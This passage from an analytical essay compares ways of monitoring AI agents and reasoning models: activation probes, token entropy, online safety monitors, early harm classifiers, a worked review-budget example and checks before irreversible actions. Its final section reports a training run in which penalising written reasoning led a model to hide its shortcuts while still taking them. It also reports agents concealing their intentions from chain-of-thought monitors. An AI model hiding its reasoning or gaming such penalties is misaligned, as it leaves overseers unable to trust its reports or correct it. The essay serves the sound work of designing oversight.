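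The probes were right at least 80% of the time when tested on equal numbers of important and removable steps. They used only the text up to the step in question, so a monitor could run them live. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the same steps by reading them, was right at most 60% of the time. Du and colleagues also found that untrained judges failed to pick out the decisive steps.

The probes worked about equally well when the researchers ran one model's reasoning through a second model and read the second model's activations. A developer who can see a closed model's reasoning, but not its activations, might therefore get the same signal by running that reasoning through an open model.

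An accuracy of 80% is less useful for choosing a handful of steps than it sounds. Suppose a run has 100 steps, one of them decisive, and the probe classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It flags the decisive step in 80% of runs, but it also flags about 20 other steps per run. A reviewer who checked five flagged steps at random would reach the decisive one in fewer than 20% of runs. Checking the steps with the highest scores should work better, but accuracy on a balanced test doesn't measure how much better.

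"Important" also has a different meaning here, because Nikankin and colleagues made the model answer from the remaining steps. This is similar to the forced answers in *Thought Anchors*, which favoured calculations over the choice of a method. Nikankin and colleagues' labels may also depend partly on the order in which they deleted steps. When activations guided the deletions, 18–31% of the steps leading up to the answer remained. Deleting steps in random order left only 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points more in nine of ten comparisons, and left less in the tenth. Several different sets of steps may therefore have been sufficient, so some steps may have looked removable only because others could do the same job.

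Other researchers use the model's confidence in its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured it after each reasoning step and found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. Probes on the activations could detect whether this had happened. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. A monitor used only to check the answer could likewise skip the later steps. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) estimates a step's contribution by measuring how much an intervention changes the model's confidence.

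Both methods suit questions with a short answer. An agent's run may have no answer to be confident about, and even if it does, settling on that answer is not the same as reaching the point of commitment. In the refund run, the agent had mostly settled on paying at step 2, but the shop could still have blocked the payment at step 3.

### Uncertain tokens

A signal that needs no extra model is how unsure the model was of its next token. The usual measure is entropy:

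$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. The support agent that looks up the order with probability 0.637, and otherwise escalates, asks a question or denies the request, has an entropy of 0.96. The maximum for four options is 1.39. If the agent chose between two options with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy would be only 0.06.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* is the best-known evidence that such tokens matter. It trained models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, but updated them only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well as one trained on every token. A 32-billion-parameter model did better, by 7.71 points on AIME 2024 and 11.04 on AIME 2025. Training only on the other 80% of tokens made performance markedly worse.

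This shows where training has most of its effect over many examples, but an individual uncertain token may not have affected its own answer. For example, a model may give "grant" and "approve" similar probabilities when either word leads to the same refund. And 20% of tokens is still a lot to review, since it would be 840 tokens in a chain of 4,200.

Entropy is better at ruling out forks than at finding them, because under the averaging rule a near-certain token can't be a large fork. But a near-certain token can still be a mistake, and such mistakes are the most likely to recur. If an agent misreads the same file in nearly every run, the entropy at the misreading is close to zero, so a monitor that reads only uncertain tokens, or looks only for forks, will miss the error.

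A classifier trained on the effects of tokens might do better than raw uncertainty. Ziashahabi, Bakman and colleagues built one to make models faster in *Reject Only Critical Tokens*. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it, normally rejecting enough tokens to keep the output's probabilities exactly as if the large model had written it. Their classifier picks out "pivot" tokens, which would make the final output worse, and the system rejects only those. It runs up to 2.5 times as fast with comparable quality. This is encouraging for concentrating effort on a few tokens, but the test measured average quality, so a classifier could pass it while missing most of the rare tokens that lead to harm.

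### Monitors that read during generation

Most monitors that work during generation score the text so far and raise an alarm if it seems unsafe, rather than looking for decisive points. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) studied a particularly simple design in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A verifier, usually a second model, gives a safety score after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The alarm can halt the run or trigger a review by a stronger verifier or a person.

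To set the threshold, a developer collects safe outputs and chooses the highest value that keeps false alarms within a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

Here $n$ is the number of safe outputs and $\hat{R}$ is the share of them that would set off the alarm at some point. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may cause at most four false alarms. The limit then holds on average for new outputs, provided they resemble the ones the developer collected.

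On mathematics problems, the monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. More complicated monitors caught more of them but flagged them later. The verifier also made a large difference. The monitor caught nearly all harmful responses in one dataset when it used a verifier trained to detect harm token by token, but fewer than 80% of harmful conversations in another dataset when it used a general-purpose safety classifier.

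Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier with the model's own uncertainty, measured by the least likely token in each step. When they allowed false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, this signal caught about half of the wrong ones, compared with over 90% for the verifier. Flagging 30% of solutions at random would catch about 30% of the wrong ones, so the uncertainty signal improved on chance by only about 20 percentage points. Confident errors would explain this result, as would uncertainty about harmless wording.

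In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a response a classifier needs to detect harm. They collected 41,944 responses from seven open models, of which 3.66% were harmful, and trained five classifiers on complete responses. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between false alarms and missed harm. Given only the first 30% of each response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their score on complete responses.

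The best classifier, a version of Llama Guard, had a precision of 0.749 and caught 87.6% of the harmful responses when it saw them in full. Among the 6,998 test responses, that is about 218 correct alarms, 73 false ones and 31 misses. Mishra and colleagues did not run a monitor that actually stops responses, so they don't report how much harmful text would appear before an alarm. They do mention an earlier streaming monitor, trained on partial text, that reached an F1 score of at least 0.95 after seeing 18% of the response on average. (F1 combines precision with the share of harmful cases caught.)

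Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, predicted whether a response would be harmful from the activations after its first token. Their method selects the neurons in each layer that best separate harmful from harmless responses, groups neurons that behave alike, and feeds the result to a small classifier. Across five benchmarks, its F1 scores were 64–79 out of 100 for Llama 3.1-8B and 72–83 for Qwen3-8B, and it scored highest of ten methods in nine of the ten comparisons.

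Some of these scores rest on very little data. The highest, 83 for Qwen3-8B on the HarmEval benchmark, was more than 26 points above the next best, but the published figures imply that only one of the 94 test responses was harmful. ForeSight caught it and raised one false alarm. Average scores also fell, to 42–59 for Llama and 59–72 for Qwen, when Wang and colleagues trained the method on one benchmark and tested it on the other four. They had kept only responses on which three judging models agreed, so a real monitor would face harder cases.

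### Did anyone test these monitors on decisive points?

None of the three teams measured how the outcome probability changed along a response. They labelled each response or conversation as a whole, and Schirmer and colleagues measured the timing of alarms as a fraction of its length. An alarm halfway through could come before, at or long after the decisive step.

The early results mainly show when chat responses become predictable. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. One model begins by saying it can't help, and another begins with "Sure!". A classifier can often distinguish these two kinds of response from the opening, so its success may come largely from recognising refusals.

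An agent can go wrong much later. In the refund run, the best possible forecast after the order lookup was a 10% chance of a wrongful refund, so no monitor could have known at that point how the run would end. Conversely, if a monitor can accurately predict harm after one token, the outcome is largely settled by then, and few decisive points can remain in the rest of the text.

### A budget of five checks

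An invented example shows how good a predictor of decisive steps would have to be. A developer runs an agent 1,000 times, with 100 steps per run, and 10 of the runs are harmful. The developer can afford a strong reviewer for five steps per run, and the reviewer recognises the harm 90% of the time when it checks the decisive step. For the same money, a cheaper monitor could read every step and catch 60% of the harmful runs.

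| How the developer spends the money | Harmful runs caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Five random steps per run | 0.45 |
| Five predicted steps, which include the decisive one 70% of the time | 6.3 |
| The same predictor, if 40% of harmful runs have no single decisive step | 3.8 |
| Cheap monitor on every step | 6 |

The second row is $10 \times 0.7 \times 0.9$. The third row assumes that the influence in four of the runs is spread over many steps, as in the experiments with hidden hints, and that the checks catch none of those four. Even with a perfect predictor, the checks would then catch only 5.4 harmful runs, fewer than the cheap monitor. If every harmful run has a decisive step, the predictor must find it at least 67% of the time for the checks to match the cheap monitor.

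The comparison with random checks overstates the predictor's advantage because it assumes that harm is visible only at the decisive step. A wrongful refund is visible in the decision, the tool call and the confirmation. If ten of the 100 steps revealed the harm, five random checks per run would catch about 3.8 harmful runs.

The 90% figure may also be too high. Decisive steps often look harmless, like the file search that was the turning point in one of Shen and colleagues' coding runs. If the reviewer recognised the harm at only half of the decisive steps, the predictor's total would fall from 6.3 to 3.5. A monitor needs to look where harm is visible and someone can still prevent it, which may be several steps after the outcome probability jumps.

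With a live predictor, a developer also has to decide whether to check a step without knowing how later steps will score. After a run, the developer can check the five steps with the highest scores. For checks during the run, the developer can set a threshold score that triggers an average of five checks per run, but some runs will then need many more checks than others.

### False alarms

Suppose the strong reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and that these errors are independent. With five checks per run, it flags about 49 of the 990 harmless runs, and someone has to sort through these false alarms to find six real ones. If the reviewer checked all 100 steps, it would flag 63% of the harmless runs, or about 628. Concentrating the checks therefore reduces false alarms as well as the amount of reviewing, which is a strong reason to do it even when reviewing every step would be easy.

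A low-compute monitor that reads every step would have to keep its false-alarm rate to about 0.05% per step to produce the same 49 false alarms. This is why Schirmer and colleagues calibrate their threshold on whole outputs rather than single steps. At a 30% false-alarm rate, the setting where their verifier caught over 90% of wrong solutions, about 297 of the 990 harmless runs would set off an alarm.

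Monitoring everything a model does can take very little compute. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) describes a probe with 12.6 million parameters, 0.16% of the size of the model it monitors. The probe ran in under a millisecond, while generating a response typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. Its F1 scores on three datasets were 83–99%, close to those of some guard models hundreds of times larger. However, the probe was trained mainly to recognise harmful requests, and the 99% score came from a dataset that excluded disguised ones. The results are therefore good evidence that monitoring can take little compute, but weaker evidence that it can catch an agent misbehaving in the middle of a long run.

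A developer with such a probe could concentrate on suspicious runs instead of suspicious steps. The budget of 5,000 checks is enough to review 50 runs in full. If those 50 included eight of the ten harmful runs, and the strong reviewer recognised 90% of them, the developer would catch 7.2 on average. Reviewing whole runs would also cover those with no single decisive step. In the chat data, the best classifier of Mishra and colleagues ranked responses well enough for this. Nobody has shown the same for agents with 100 steps, and the plan prevents harm only if the probe flags the run before the agent acts.

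### Checks before irreversible actions

A developer can also choose where to check without predicting anything about the model. The developer lists actions that are hard to undo, such as paying out money, deleting records or sending an email, and the software holds each one until a reviewer approves it. In the refund run, a check before step 3 would have stopped the payment whether the agent decided at step 2, earlier, or gradually over many sentences.

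Checking the action itself works even in cases where a search for its cause fails. Two planted instructions that duplicate each other still lead to the same tool call. If an agent can pay by card or by bank transfer, checking both covers either choice. A confident error that no entropy measure would reveal still has to pass through the action being checked.

Waiting until the agent acts also avoids some false alarms. After the agent wrote its decision to refund, 15% of rollouts ended without a payment. An alarm at that sentence would interrupt those runs too, while a check at the tool call affects only runs in which the agent tries to pay. The drawback is that the agent keeps working in the meantime.

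Suppose each harmful run in the budget example requires an action on the list, and the agent attempts at most five such actions per run. The reviewer checks them all and catches nine of the ten harmful runs. If three of the ten cause harm without using a listed action, the reviewer catches 6.3 on average, the same as the predictor in the table. The method therefore depends on how complete the list is. A developer can examine that before the agent starts work, whereas a predictor's accuracy is much harder to know in advance.

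Some harms don't involve a distinct action. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice does the damage with its text, so a monitor has to read the response as it appears. An agent may also make 30 small edits to a program that are each harmless and easy to reverse but together introduce a fault. A check before the program goes into use could catch the fault, but the reviewer would have to understand all 30 edits. And an agent that runs commands on a computer may take a potentially irreversible action at almost every step, so checking all such actions would mean checking nearly everything.

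The reviewer also needs to see more than the action. A refund call looks the same whether or not the shop's policy allows it. To judge it, the reviewer needs the policy and the customer's message, and probably the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. So although the check happens at only a few points, the reviewer may still have to read much of the run.

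For agents with a few dangerous tools, it seems better to start by checking each use of those tools before it happens and running a monitor that uses little compute on the rest of the text. A predictor of decisive steps would then need to be shown to catch something that the tool checks and the monitor miss.

### Penalising what the model writes

Checks at a few important points would produce a record of what a model wrote there and whether the reviewer objected. A developer might want to use those objections as penalties in training. The model could then learn to write differently without acting differently, which would make the checks less informative.

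*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this seems to have happened by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts had applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about 10%. Anyone who judged the training by the model's words would have seen a large improvement, although the behaviour had become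 somewhat worse.

The run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But when Google hid the reasoning from the process that gave out rewards in a similar run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the fall. *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in 2025, had reported the same general pattern. When training put too much pressure on agents' written reasoning, they hid their intentions and still took shortcuts at a significant rate.

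In the budget example, the strong reviewer's 90% sensitivity depends on what the agent writes before it acts. If training lowered that figure to 60%, the number of harmful runs caught using the predictor would fall from 6.3 to 4.2, even if the predictor still chose the right steps. The developer would see fewer alarms and could easily mistake this for progress.

Google cites this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. A developer who follows the same rule can still use a reviewer's objections to stop a run or investigate it. But the developer gives up a benefit, because *CoT Monitoring* also found that a small amount of training with such penalties made agents both more capable and better behaved. OpenAI's researchers call this loss a "monitorability tax".
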